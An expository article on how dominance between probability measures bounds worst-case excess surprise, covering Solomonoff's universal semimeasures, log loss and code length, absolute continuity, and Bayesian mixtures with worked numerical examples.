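# Universal semimeasures and dominance between probability measures as a bound on worst-case surprise

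## Predicting a sequence with probabilities and counting surprise in bits

In probability theory, one measure dominates another when it gives every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it. The fraction can be tiny, such as a millionth, but it must be the same for every event. This sets a limit, fixed in advance, on how much more surprising any event can be to someone forecasting with the dominating measure than to someone using the dominated one. Dominance plays a part in two mathematical theories of ideal reasoning. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, predicts data with a universal semimeasure, an assignment of probabilities that dominates a very large class of rivals and whose total may be less than one. Logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them,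 also has a dominance theorem.

### Measures on strings of bits

A forecaster observes a binary sequence one bit at a time. Before seeing each bit, the forecaster, who knows all the earlier ones, states a probability for 1 and a probability for 0. Sterkenburg (2026) starts from this task in *Solomonoff Induction*, a philosophical examination of Solomonoff's theory. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that one can rewrite classification, regression and everyday questions about tomorrow's weather as continuing a string of past observations. The bits may come from any source, including a coin, the digits of π, or an opponent who knows the forecaster's method.

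A measure, written μ, packs a forecaster's opinions about the whole future into one function. It assigns a probability μ(x) to every finite string x of 0s and 1s, subject to two conditions, in which ∅ is the empty string and x0 and x1 are the string x with one more bit at the end:

μ(∅) = 1

μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x) for every x

The number μ(x) is the probability that the sequence begins with x. Every sequence begins with the empty string, so the empty string has probability 1. A sequence that begins with x must continue with either 0 or 1, so μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1). For a semimeasure, the sum on the right may be less than the probability of x. The uniform measure, which describes a fair coin, gives every string of length n the probability 2^-n. At the other extreme, a measure can put all its probability on a single infinite sequence such as 010101…, giving probability 1 to each beginning of that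 sequence and 0 to all other strings.

To predict the next bit b after a string x, the forecaster divides:

μ(b | x) = μ(xb) / μ(x)

The second condition ensures that the predictions for 0 and 1 add up to 1. Conversely, anyone who has a rule for stating probabilities round by round can multiply them along a string, and the products form a measure. Sterkenburg quotes the remark that a predictor would "go into a coma" after seeing a string to which it had given probability 0. It would have no next prediction to make, because calculating one would require dividing by zero.

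After n bits, k of them 1s, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next 1 a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2). Unlike the fair coin's forecast, which stays at 1/2, the rule's forecast starts at 1/2 and moves toward the observed frequency. The rule gives the successive bits of 1101 probabilities of 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5, so the probability of the whole string is their product, 1/20. The same calculation gives 1/30 for 1100. These two probabilities add up to 1/12, which is the rule's probability for 110, as the second condition requires.

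### Surprise and why it adds up

When a forecaster gave probability p to what then happened, the forecaster's surprise is −log2 p bits. This is 0 bits for an event given probability 1, 1 bit for probability 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, and about 10 bits for 1/1000. Surprise grows without limit as p approaches 0, so it is infinite if an event the forecaster declared impossible happens. Machine-learning researchers call the same quantity log loss or cross-entropy. Developers train large language models to keep it low when predicting the next token of a text, and *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy* (2025) presents this task as a recent form of the forecasting problem.

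Other penalties for bad forecasts exist, such as the squared error. The logarithm has the advantage that it turns products into sums. Write the string as x = x1x2…xn. By the division rule, each prediction is a ratio of two neighbouring string probabilities, and when one multiplies the ratios everything cancels except the last numerator and the first denominator:

μ(x1) / μ(∅) × μ(x1x2) / μ(x1) × … × μ(x1…xn) / μ(x1…xn−1) = μ(x) / μ(∅) = μ(x)

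This is the chain rule of probability. Taking −log2 of both sides gives the total surprise over all n rounds:

surprise in round 1 + … + surprise in round n = −log2 μ(x)

So the total surprise depends only on the probability of the whole string. The table applies the fair coin and Laplace's rule to the string 1101, one symbol at a time.

| Round | Bit | Fair coin: probability | Fair coin: surprise | Laplace's rule: probability | Laplace's rule: surprise |
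|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.585 |
| 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/5 | 0.737 |
| Whole string | 1101 | 1/16 | 4 | 1/20 | 4.322 |

The column sums agree with the direct calculation, since −log2(1/16) = 4 and −log2(1/20) ≈ 4.322. Laplace's rule gains a little in rounds 2 and 4, when the majority bit appears, but loses more than that on the 0 in round 3. If the 0 came last, as in 1110, the four surprises would be 1, 0.585, 0.415 and 2.322 bits. The 0 would be more surprising than in 1101, but the total would again be 4.322 because the rule gives both sequences the same probability.

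Measuring surprise with the logarithm also gives forecasters a reason to state what they believe. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* (Grünwald, 2004) presents the information inequality, which states that if a distribution P generates the data, P has a lower expected surprise than any other distribution. For a coin that shows 1 with probability 3/4, a forecaster who says 3/4 has an expected surprise of 0.81 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for one who says 1/2 and 1.14 bits for one who says 0.95. This theorem is about averages and assumes a true P, whereas the sum above is an identity that holds for each individual string without that assumption.

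### Surprise as code length

Bits of surprise are also bits in the sense of binary digits. Suppose a sender wants to transmit one of several messages in binary, and the receiver also knows their probabilities. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), Shannon showed how to assign a message of probability p a codeword of m digits, where m is log2(1/p) rounded up to a whole number. The sender lists the messages from most to least probable, adds up the probabilities of all the messages before a given one, writes that sum as a binary fraction, and keeps the first m digits after the binary point. With four messages of probability 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the sums are 0, 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, and the codewords are 0, 10, 110 and 111. A message of probability 2^-k gets k digits. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends without separators.

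Codes with that last feature are called prefix codes, and they correspond to probability assignments in both directions. This follows from the Kraft inequality, which also appears in the background to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026). By this inequality, a prefix code with lengths L1, L2, … exists exactly when the numbers 2^-L1, 2^-L2, … add up to at most 1. Any prefix code therefore yields probabilities, though they may add up to less than 1. For example, a code whose only words are 0 and 10 gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/4, leaving 1/4 unused. Grünwald calls the result a defective distribution and suggests picturing the missing probability as assigned to an imaginary outcome that never occurs.

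Rounding up adds less than one digit if the sender rounds once for the whole string, but it can add many more if the sender rounds at every symbol. For example, Laplace's rule gives a string of one hundred 1s a probability of 1/101, so its surprise is 6.66 bits and its codeword has 7 digits. A sender who encoded each bit separately would need at least 100 digits, because each bit would take at least one.

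Arithmetic coding produces the short codeword while still taking one prediction at a time. It starts with the interval between 0 and 1 and, at each symbol, keeps a slice of the current interval in proportion to the symbol's predicted probability. For 1101 under Laplace's rule, with the upper slice for a 1 and the lower for a 0, the interval shrinks to [1/2, 1), then [2/3, 1), then [2/3, 3/4), then [7/10, 3/4). Its final width is 1/20, the probability of the string. The sender then transmits enough binary digits to identify a place inside it. Five digits are enough here because every binary fraction that begins 0.10111 lies in the interval. *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) puts the method's overhead at 2/n bits per symbol for a message of n symbols, against 1 bit per symbol for Huffman coding, an older method with a separate codeword for each symbol. *Compressing combinatorial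 objects* (2016) gives the corresponding guarantee for the total length, which is within 2 bits of −log2 of the string's probability for every input sequence, not just the average one.

Grünwald stresses that a sender can use the code for P without assuming that P, or any distribution, generated the data. A forecaster's total surprise on a string is the length, to within a bit or two, of the file you get by encoding the string with the forecaster's probabilities.

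### Excess surprise

No forecaster can guarantee a small total surprise on every string. The probabilities of the 2^n strings of length n add up to 1, so at least one string has a probability of 2^-n or less, which means a surprise of n bits or more. No forecaster can therefore have a better worst case than the fair coin, whose total is n bits on every string. Totals far below n are also rare. Grünwald calculates that no code shortens more than a fraction 2^-k of the strings of length n by more than k bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits.

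A forecaster can still hope to do nearly as well as some other forecaster. The excess surprise of ν over μ on a string x, which much of the literature calls regret, is the difference between their totals:

−log2 ν(x) − (−log2 μ(x)) = log2( μ(x) / ν(x) )

The excess of ν over μ on a string is the base-2 logarithm of μ's probability for the string divided by ν's. An excess of k bits means that μ gave the string 2^k times as much probability as ν did, or equivalently that ν's file is k digits longer, ignoring rounding. A negative excess means that ν gave the string more probability than μ did. On 1101, the excess of Laplace's rule over the fair coin is log2(20/16), or about 0.32 bits.

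The gap in total surprise between two sensible forecasters can grow large. On one hundred 1s, the surprise is 100 bits under the fair coin and 6.66 bits under Laplace's rule, a gap of over 93 bits, and each further 1 adds nearly another bit. Laplace's rule does worse than the coin on balanced strings, but by much less. Its surprise is 3.0 bits higher on any string of fifty 1s and fifty 0s, and 6.3 bits higher on ten thousand bits, half of them 1s. This gap also grows without limit, but only about as fast as half the logarithm of the length.

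A forecaster can also be compared with a whole class of others. *Precise Regret Bounds for Log-loss via a Truncated Bayesian Algorithm* (2022), like much work on the subject, uses as its benchmark the member of the class that did best in hindsight on the string that occurred. Laplace's rule does well by this standard when the class is all coins of fixed bias. Let x have length n and contain k 1s, and let C be the number of strings with that length and that many 1s. A coin of fixed bias gives all C strings the same probability, and these probabilities sum to at most 1, so it gives x at most 1/C. Laplace's rule gives x exactly 1/((n + 1)C). Its surprise therefore exceeds that of the best coin by at most log2(n + 1) bits, which is under 10 bits after a thousand rounds, whatever the string.

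### Computable forecasters

Coins of fixed bias are a small class of forecasters, and none of them can predict a pattern as simple as 010101…. A far larger class contains every forecaster that a computer program could carry out. A function is computable if a machine can follow one finite list of instructions to get the right output for every input, with no limit on time or memory (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Turing Machines*). *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (Turing, 1936) was the first paper to describe a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine and then does what that machine would do, much as one laptop runs many programs.

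Probabilities can have endless decimals, so a measure μ counts as computable if a program can take any string x and any margin of error and return a fraction within that margin of μ(x). The fair coin, Laplace's rule, and the measure that puts all its probability on the binary digits of π are all computable. Each program is a finite text, so an infinite list of all the computable measures exists, but no program can produce it without errors or omissions.

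Even the logarithmic growth that Laplace's rule achieves against coins might seem unattainable against a class this large. Could one forecaster do better still and guarantee, for each member of the class, that it never falls more than some fixed number of bits behind that member on any sequence, however long?

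## The definition of dominance and the bound it puts on surprise

A forecaster who uses ν can guarantee never to fall more than a fixed number of bits behind a rival who uses μ exactly when ν dominates μ. The definition is one inequality. The measure ν dominates the measure μ if there is a constant c > 0 such that

ν(x) ≥ c·μ(x) for every finite string x

The same c must work for strings of every length, but it may depend on μ, so one measure can dominate many others with a different constant for each. The same definition applies to semimeasures.

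To turn the inequality into bits, take a string x to which μ gives positive probability. Dividing both sides by c·ν(x) gives μ(x)/ν(x) ≤ 1/c, and taking logarithms gives

log2( μ(x) / ν(x) ) ≤ log2(1/c)

The left side is the excess surprise of ν over μ on x. Every step also works in reverse, so ν dominates μ with constant c exactly when this excess is at most log2(1/c) bits on every string. A constant of 1/8 allows an excess of up to 3 bits, and a constant of one in a million allows just under 20. If ν(x) = 0 while μ(x) > 0, the excess is infinite and no positive c satisfies the inequality, so ν can dominate μ only if it assigns positive probability to every string that μ does. Strings with μ(x) = 0 satisfy the inequality automatically.

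For two measures, c cannot exceed 1, because both give the empty string probability 1. If c equals 1, the measures are identical. The probabilities of the strings of length n add up to 1 under each measure, so ν cannot give one string more probability than μ does without giving another less.

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, notes that game theorists call the same property having a grain of truth. For measures the phrase is literally accurate, because ν is a mixture that contains μ. When c is below 1, ν equals c·μ + (1 − c)·ρ, where ρ = (ν − c·μ)/(1 − c) is never negative and satisfies both conditions for a measure. One could therefore generate ν's sequences by drawing from μ with probability c and from ρ otherwise. Two unrelated ideas are also called dominance. In stochastic dominance, one gamble has at least as high a chance as another of exceeding any given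 payoff. In decision theory, one option dominates another if it does at least as well however the world turns out.

For a given pair, the smallest upper bound on the excess is the largest excess over all strings, or the limit that the excesses approach if none is largest. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, identify this quantity as the Rényi divergence of order infinity, and report that statisticians who work on minimum description length call it worst-case regret. Rényi divergence does not decrease as its order increases, so this quantity is at least as large as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which has order 1 and is the expected excess if μ generates the data.

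### A ceiling on the excess, in one direction

Dominance bounds only how much ν's surprise can exceed μ's, so ν's surprise can still be large when μ's is. Suppose ν dominates μ with constant 1/8, which allows ν at most 3 bits more surprise than μ. If μ is the fair coin, its surprise after a thousand bits is 1000 bits whatever the sequence, and ν's can be as high as 1003. If μ instead puts all its probability on the binary digits of π, ν's total surprise on those digits never exceeds 3 bits. But if the sequence departs from π at the fiftieth bit, μ's surprise becomes infinite, and from then on the bound no longer limits ν's surprise.

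The bound also allows ν to do much better than μ. *Universal Semimeasures* (Hay, 2007), which defines dominance directly as a worst-case limit on error in bits, gives an example with two semimeasures. Both give the empty string probability 1. For a string of n ≥ 1 symbols, ν gives probability 2^-(n+10) and μ gives 2^-2n, so their surprises are n + 10 and 2n bits. ν's surprise exceeds μ's by 10 − n bits, which is never more than 10, while μ's exceeds ν's by n − 10 bits, which grows without limit. So ν dominates μ, but μ does not dominate ν.

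Dominance can also hold in both directions. Let ν be the fair coin, and let μ be the measure under which the first bit is 1 with probability 1/4 and every later bit is a fair coin toss. On strings that begin with 1, the surprise under μ is one bit greater than under ν. On strings that begin with 0, the surprise under ν is greater by log2(3/2), or about 0.585 bits. Later bits don't change either gap, so each measure dominates the other.

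Becoming nearly certain of the right answer is not enough for dominance if it happens too slowly. Let μ be certain that every bit is 1. Laplace's rule gives a run of n 1s a probability of 1/(n + 1), so its excess over μ is log2(n + 1) bits, which outgrows every constant. Now compare a forecaster who gives the next 1 a probability of 1 − 1/(n + 1)² in round n, so that the forecasts run 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on. Their product after n rounds is

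(n + 2) / (2(n + 1))

which is always above 1/2. This forecaster never falls a full bit behind μ, and so dominates it with constant 1/2. Both forecasters approach certainty. But the probabilities that Laplace's rule leaves for a 0, which are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, add up to infinity, whereas 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum.

### Chaining bounds and spending them

Dominance is transitive. If ν(x) ≥ c·μ(x) and μ(x) ≥ d·ρ(x) for every x, then ν(x) ≥ c·d·ρ(x) for every x. The constants multiply, so the bounds in bits add. If one forecaster is at most 3 bits behind a second, and the second is at most 5 bits behind a third, then the first is at most 8 bits behind the third. The worst case may be lower than 8 bits, because the two gaps may be largest on different strings. In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, Hutter (2005) examines which of seven classes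 of measures and semimeasures contain a member that dominates all of another class. Transitivity helps reduce the 49 possible pairings to four cases.

A second rule describes what remains of the bound partway through a sequence. Suppose x has already occurred and μ(x) > 0. For any continuation y, the division rule for predictions gives

ν(y | x) = ν(xy) / ν(x) ≥ c·μ(xy) / ν(x) = ( c·μ(x) / ν(x) ) · μ(y | x)

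So ν's predictions after x dominate μ's predictions after x, with the new constant c·μ(x)/ν(x). In bits, the new ceiling is

log2(1/c) − log2( μ(x) / ν(x) )

This is the old ceiling minus the excess that ν has already incurred. The bound therefore applies to the whole sequence and does not reset each round. With a ceiling of 3 bits, a forecaster who is 2 bits behind after x can lose at most 1 more. If the forecaster is 4 bits ahead after x, the excess so far is −4, and the forecaster can still lose up to 7 bits. The remaining ceiling can never be negative. If it reaches zero, the new constant is 1, and the two measures must give the same forecasts in every later round that has positive probability under μ.

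The forecaster who gives a 1 probabilities of 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on can lose at most 1 bit more in total than the rival who is certain of 1s. If only 1s appear, the forecaster loses 0.415 bits in the first round. After ten rounds, all later losses together can add at most 0.126 bits, and after a hundred rounds at most 0.014 bits, however long the sequence continues.

If μ gives probability 1 to every bit that occurs, its surprise is always 0 bits, so ν's excess surprise can never shrink. A bound of 3 bits on that excess then means that ν can give the actual bit a probability of 1/2 or less in at most three rounds. If μ is uncertain, ν's surprise can be lower than μ's in some rounds and higher in others, so the same bound doesn't limit the number of bad rounds. The bound also doesn't limit how late a mistake can come. A forecaster could copy μ for a billion rounds, give probability 1/8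 to a bit to which μ gives probability 1, and then copy μ again. If that bit occurs, the mistake adds 3 bits of excess surprise, the same as it would in the first round.

### Why a fair coin does not dominate a biased one

The fair coin, as ν, does not dominate a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, as μ. Each head adds log2(0.75/0.5), or 0.585 bits, to the fair coin's excess surprise, and each tail subtracts one bit. Six heads in a row bring the excess to 3.5 bits, more than the 3 bits that c = 1/8 allows. A run of n heads brings it to 0.585n bits, so a long enough run rules out any positive c. The excess also grows on typical data. If the biased coin generates the tosses, about three in four are heads, and the excess grows by 0.19 bits per toss on average.

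Yet the fair coin gives every finite string a positive probability, and for strings of any one length a constant does exist. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, study a weaker form of dominance in which the constant may shrink with the length n of the string:

ν(x) ≥ c_n·μ(x) for every string x of length n

Suppose ν(x) ≥ c_n μ(x) for every binary string x of length n. If ν is the fair coin, this holds for every measure μ with c_n = 2^-n, because no measure gives any string a probability above 1. A bound that holds this trivially is no use for prediction. Ryabko and Hutter prove that if c_n shrinks slowly enough that log(1/c_n) grows more slowly than n, and μ generates the data, then the expected gap between ν's and μ's forecasts, averaged over the rounds so far, tends to zero. Laplace's rule meets this condition against every coin of fixed bias,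 with c_n = 1/(n + 1).

If the constant c_n shrinks towards zero, the inequality does not guarantee that ν predicts well in every round from some point on. Ryabko and Hutter show that however slowly c_n shrinks, some pair of measures satisfies the inequality although ν's forecasts never converge to μ's. Leike gives their construction. Let μ again be certain that every bit is 1, and let ν agree except in widely spaced rounds, such as 1, 10, 100, 1000 and so on, when it gives 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each. After a million rounds of 1s, ν's total surprise is only 7 bits more than μ's, but there is always another round in which ν gives probability 1/2 to a bit that μ is certain of. A fixed constant would make that impossible, because each such round adds one bit to the difference and the constant puts a finite limit on it.

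### Absolute continuity

Many authors also use "dominance" for absolute continuity, an older and weaker relation from probability theory. The measure μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ν if every event that has probability 0 under ν also has probability 0 under μ. An event here is a set of infinite sequences that has a probability, such as the set of sequences containing infinitely many 1s. Unlike the definition of dominance, this one involves no constant. Ryabko, in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020), gives "dominated by" as another name for absolute continuity. Sterkenburg uses "dominated" for absolute continuity in one proof and "domination" for the inequality with a constant in the next. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes the two relations and presents dominance as the stronger.

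A small example shows the distance between them. Let ν be the fair coin. Let μ place the first 1 at position k with probability 1/(k(k + 1)), and toss a fair coin after that. These probabilities are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on, and they add up to 1. (Round by round, this μ follows Laplace's rule until the first 1 appears and then gives up on learning.)

A string that consists of k − 1 zeros and then a 1 has probability 2^-k under the fair coin, so the fair coin's excess on it is

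k − log2( k(k + 1) )

This is 20 − 8.7 = 11.3 bits at k = 20 and 86.7 bits at k = 100. It grows without limit, so the fair coin does not dominate μ.

The two measures nevertheless agree about which events have probability 0. We can split an event A into pieces by the position k of the first 1, leaving out the sequence with no 1, which has probability 0 under both measures. Within piece k, μ's probabilities are those of the fair coin ν multiplied by 2^k/(k(k + 1)). These multipliers are positive, so μ(A) = 0 exactly when every piece has probability 0 under ν, and therefore exactly when ν(A) = 0. The multipliers have no upper limit, so ν does not dominate μ. Their minimum is 2/3, at k = 2 and k = 3, so μ dominates ν, and its surprise never exceeds ν's by more than 0.585 bits.

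| Forecaster ν | Rival μ | Largest excess of ν on strings of length n (bits) | Does ν dominate μ? | Is μ absolutely continuous with respect to ν? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 75% coin | 0.585n | No | No |
| Laplace's rule | 75% coin | about half of log2 n | No | No |
| Fair coin | First 1 at k with probability 1/(k(k + 1)) | n − log2(n + 1) | No | Yes |
| First 1 at k with probability 1/(k(k + 1)) | Fair coin | 0.585, for n ≥ 2 | Yes | Yes |

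Laplace's rule has a much smaller worst case against the 75% coin than the fair coin has against the first-1 measure. But the first-1 measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the fair coin, while the 75% coin is not absolutely continuous with respect to Laplace's rule. This is because absolute continuity depends on the sequences that μ is likely to produce. The event that heads make up 3/4 of the tosses in the long run has probability 1 under the 75% coin but probability 0 under Laplace's rule, because the rule behaves like a coin whose bias was drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and such a draw has probability 0 of being exactly 3/4. On the likely sequences, the excess therefore keeps growing slowly forever. Under the first-1 measure, a 1 sooner or later appears with probability 1, and the excess stays constant from then on.

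Leike states the general rule in terms of the ratio ν(x)/μ(x) as the string x grows. Dominance means that the ratio stays above a fixed positive number on every string with positive μ-probability. Absolute continuity means only that, with μ-probability 1, the ratio does not tend to zero. Under absolute continuity, the excess surprise in bits therefore has a finite ceiling on almost every sequence drawn from μ, but no single ceiling is guaranteed to cover them all.

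Even the average excess can be infinite. In the first-1 example, the excess of k − log2(k(k + 1)) occurs with probability 1/(k(k + 1)) under μ. Multiplying the two and adding over all k gives the divergent series 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … minus a convergent one. Leike uses a milder example, in which each bit has a 2/3 chance of being 1 under μ until the first 0, and each later bit is a fair coin toss. The fair coin's average excess is then only about a quarter of a bit, although its excess on a run of n 1s is 0.415n bits, which is also unbounded. Leike describes such constructions as punching a hole in the fair coin at a single infinite sequence. Absolute continuity still holds because the sequence has probability 0, but dominance fails on the strings leading up to it.

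### From finite strings to all events

The definition of dominance refers only to finite strings, but for measures the inequality holds for every event, with the same constant. This matters because many interesting hypotheses, such as "the pattern continues forever", are about the whole infinite sequence.

Each finite string x corresponds to the event that the sequence begins with x. As Hutter explains, the probabilities of these events determine the probability of every event built from them by complements and countable unions. The standard way to calculate ν(A) for such an event A is to cover A with a finite or infinite list of finite strings, so that every sequence in A begins with at least one of them, and add up the strings' probabilities. The greatest lower bound of these totals over all covers is ν(A).

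Take first an event U that consists of all sequences beginning with some string on a list. Mathematicians call such an event an open set. Delete from the list every string that merely extends another string on it. The remaining strings x1, x2, … describe events that do not overlap, so their probabilities add up:

ν(U) = ν(x1) + ν(x2) + … ≥ c·( μ(x1) + μ(x2) + … ) = c·μ(U)

Now let A be any event and ε any positive margin. Choose an open set U that contains A and has ν(U) ≤ ν(A) + ε. Then

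c·μ(A) ≤ c·μ(U) ≤ ν(U) ≤ ν(A) + ε

Since ε can be arbitrarily small, ν(A) ≥ c·μ(A). Van Erven and Harremoës reach the same conclusion differently, by showing that the worst case over events about the first n symbols rises to the worst case over all events as n grows.

So μ is absolutely continuous with respect to ν, because μ(A) = 0 whenever ν(A) = 0. Applying the inequality to the complement of A gives the upper bound ν(A) ≤ 1 − c·(1 − μ(A)). If c = 1/8, an event with probability 1 under μ has probability at least 1/8 under ν, and an event with probability 0 under μ has probability at most 7/8 under ν.

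The result corrects the intuition that dominance must be defined over whole sets to detect some differences between distributions. In the forum post *Strict Dominance for the Modified Demski Prior*, Demski defines dominance over all events and calls this stricter than the usual definition, which Demski describes as closer to bounded regret. The post compares a prior built from logical theories with a universal semimeasure, and its argument relies on a set of sequences that has positive probability although no single sequence in it does. As an analogy, Demski takes a distribution Q that gives positive probability to every rational number between 0 and 1, and a distribution R that is an even mixture of Q and the uniform distribution. R gives positive probability to the same individual numbers as Q, but it gives the set of irrational numbers probability 1/2, while Q gives that set probability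 0.

A commenter replied with a proof that the two definitions are equivalent for measures, and the difference appears on finite strings in Demski's own analogy. Suppose Q gives the rationals probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first ten then hold all but 1/1024 of Q's probability. If the line from 0 to 1 is cut into 2^20 equal intervals, one for each string of 20 binary digits, at most ten intervals contain those rationals. The other million or so share a probability of at most 2^-10 under Q, so at least one of them has no more than about 2^-30. R gives that interval at least half its length, which is 2^-21. The surprise on that string is therefore at least about 9 bits greater under Q than under R, and the gap grows without limit with more rationals and finer intervals. The mistake is to treat a finite string as if it were a single infinite sequence. A string stands for a whole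 interval, and dominance can fail because the ratio of R's probability to Q's has no upper bound across ever smaller intervals, even though it is finite on each one.

### Sequences that may stop

The proof above adds up probabilities, so it needs true measures. A semimeasure loses some probability at each string, so its values on strings alone don't determine the probability of every event. The commenter on Demski's post noted that the answer for a universal semimeasure depends on how one extends it from strings to events.

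Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe one natural extension that allows sequences to be finite as well as infinite. They treat the probability missing at x, ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1), as the probability that the sequence stops right after x. If ν gives the empty string probability 1, exactly one probability measure on the combined set of finite and infinite sequences fits this reading. Their simplest example is a semimeasure that gives every nonempty string of length n the probability 2^-(n+1). It describes a source that has probability 1/2 of stopping before it produces anything, and otherwise tosses a fair coin forever.

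Let this semimeasure be μ, and let ν be the fair coin. On every string ν(x) ≥ μ(x), so ν dominates μ with constant 1. But the event "the sequence stops at once" has probability 1/2 under μ and 0 under ν, so the surprise under ν is infinite if it happens. Hay therefore distinguishes weak dominance, the usual inequality on strings, from strong dominance, which also requires ν to give each event "the sequence stops right after x" at least c times the probability that μ gives it. The grain-of-truth reading also requires strong dominance, since ν − c·μ is a semimeasure only if the missing probability of ν at each string is at least c times that of μ.

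The distinction disappears when μ is a true measure, because μ then gives stopping a probability of 0 and the extra requirement holds automatically. This is the usual case in prediction, where ν may be a semimeasure but the distributions compared with it are measures. *Randomness and Semi-measures* (Bienvenu, Hölzl and colleagues, 2013) trims off the missing probability of a semimeasure ν by replacing ν(x) with the limit, as n grows, of the total probability that ν gives to the extensions of x of length n. This limit is the probability that the sequence begins with x and never stops. If ν dominates a measure μ with constant c, the total at every length n is at least c times μ's total, which is c·μ(x), so the trimmed version dominates μ with the same c. The trimmed version may give the empty string a probability below 1, but it loses no more as strings get longer. Bienvenu and colleagues point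 out that a universal semimeasure trimmed in this way still dominates every computable measure.

Wyeth and Hutter consider it just as natural to interpret missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. Under that interpretation, a semimeasure ν represents the set of all measures that give each event at least as much probability as ν does. Every measure p in the set satisfies p(x) ≥ ν(x) ≥ c·μ(x), so a forecaster who fills in the missing probability using any of them keeps the original ceiling of log2(1/c) bits.

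## Building a prior that dominates a whole class

A forecaster can dominate many rivals at once by averaging them. Take a finite or infinite list of measures μ1, μ2, … and give each a positive weight w1, w2, …, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture ξ gives a string x the weighted sum of the members' probabilities:

ξ(x) = w1·μ1(x) + w2·μ2(x) + …

No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms:

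ξ(x) ≥ w_i·μ_i(x) for every i and every x

So ξ dominates each member μ_i with constant w_i, and its surprise never exceeds that of μ_i by more than log2(1/w_i) bits. Sterkenburg presents this as an optimality theorem for pooling many forecasters' predictions, because it limits the extra surprise from pooling on every sequence. Ryabko, in *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors*, warns that the argument "may take some time to assimilate", since the bound depends only on the weight chosen at the start, not on the source of the data.

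If the weights add up to 1, ξ is a measure, because averaging preserves both conditions for a measure. Bayesian statisticians call the weights a prior distribution over the members, and many writers call ξ a prior too. Hutter notes that, for prediction, it is not important in itself whether ξ belongs to the class it dominates. Often it does not. For example, a mixture of two coins with different biases is not a coin of any fixed bias, because its forecast changes as the tosses come in.

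### Reweighting the members after each bit

The forecaster can run a mixture without calculating the probability of a whole string. The members' weights initially add up to 1. In each round, the forecaster announces the weighted average of the members' forecasts. When the bit arrives, the forecaster updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying each member's weight by the probability that member gave to the bit, then dividing all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1 again.

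After a string x, the current weight of member i is w_i·μ_i(x)/ξ(x). Averaging the members' forecasts for the next bit b with these weights gives ξ(xb)/ξ(x), which is the mixture's prediction. If a member gives probability 0 to a bit that occurs, its weight falls to 0 and stays there.

Suppose the members are a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, with weight 1/2 each, and every toss lands heads.

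| Heads so far | Weight of the 75% coin | Mixture's forecast for heads | Excess over the 75% coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.625 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.650 | 0.263 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.673 | 0.469 |
| 5 | 0.884 | 0.721 | 0.822 |
| 10 | 0.983 | 0.746 | 0.975 |

After ten heads, the total surprise is 10 bits for the fair coin, 4.15 for the 75% coin and 5.13 for the mixture. The mixture's total is 0.975 bits more than the 75% coin's, just under the limit of log2(2) = 1 bit.

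The weights also give the excess exactly. Rearranging the formula for the current weight shows that the excess of ξ over member i is

log2( current weight of i / initial weight of i )

The bound also follows from the fact that a weight can never exceed 1. After ten heads, the mixture can lose at most another 0.025 bits to the 75% coin. The fair coin's weight has dropped to 0.017, so the mixture is 4.87 bits ahead of the fair coin and could later lose up to 5.87 bits to it if the tosses begin to balance out.

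The guarantee applies to the total over all rounds, not to each round. Ryabko and Hutter illustrate this by mixing a good forecaster with one that is usually better but occasionally terrible. Suppose every outcome is a 1 and the good forecaster is Laplace's rule. The erratic forecaster gives a 1 probability 1 in every round except rounds 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, each the square of the one before, when it gives a 1 probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. With equal initial weights, the erratic forecaster holds nearly all the weight just before round 65,536. In that round the mixture gives a 1 a probability of about 0.6%, while Laplace's rule gives it a probability close to 1. The mixture loses 7.4 bits in that round, but it was 8 bits ahead of Laplace's rule before the round and is still 0.6 bits ahead afterwards.

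### The price of a larger class

With M members of equal weight, the mixture's surprise exceeds that of the best member by at most log2 M bits. For a class of 1,024 forecasters, this bound is 10 bits, however long the sequence and however strange the forecasters, and doubling the class adds one bit. Spread over a long sequence, the excess is small. Grünwald considers nine coins with biases 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. The bound is log2 9, or 3.17 bits, for the whole sequence, while even the best of the nine coins has a surprise of at least 0.15 bits on every toss.

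The term log2(1/w_i) is also the number of bits a sender can use to name member i. The sender could first name the member that fits the data best and then encode the data with that member's probabilities. Grünwald shows that the mixture's code is never longer than this two-part code, because the mixture adds up the contributions of all the members while the two-part code uses only the largest. For the ten heads, the two-part code takes 5.15 bits and the mixture 5.13, ignoring rounding.

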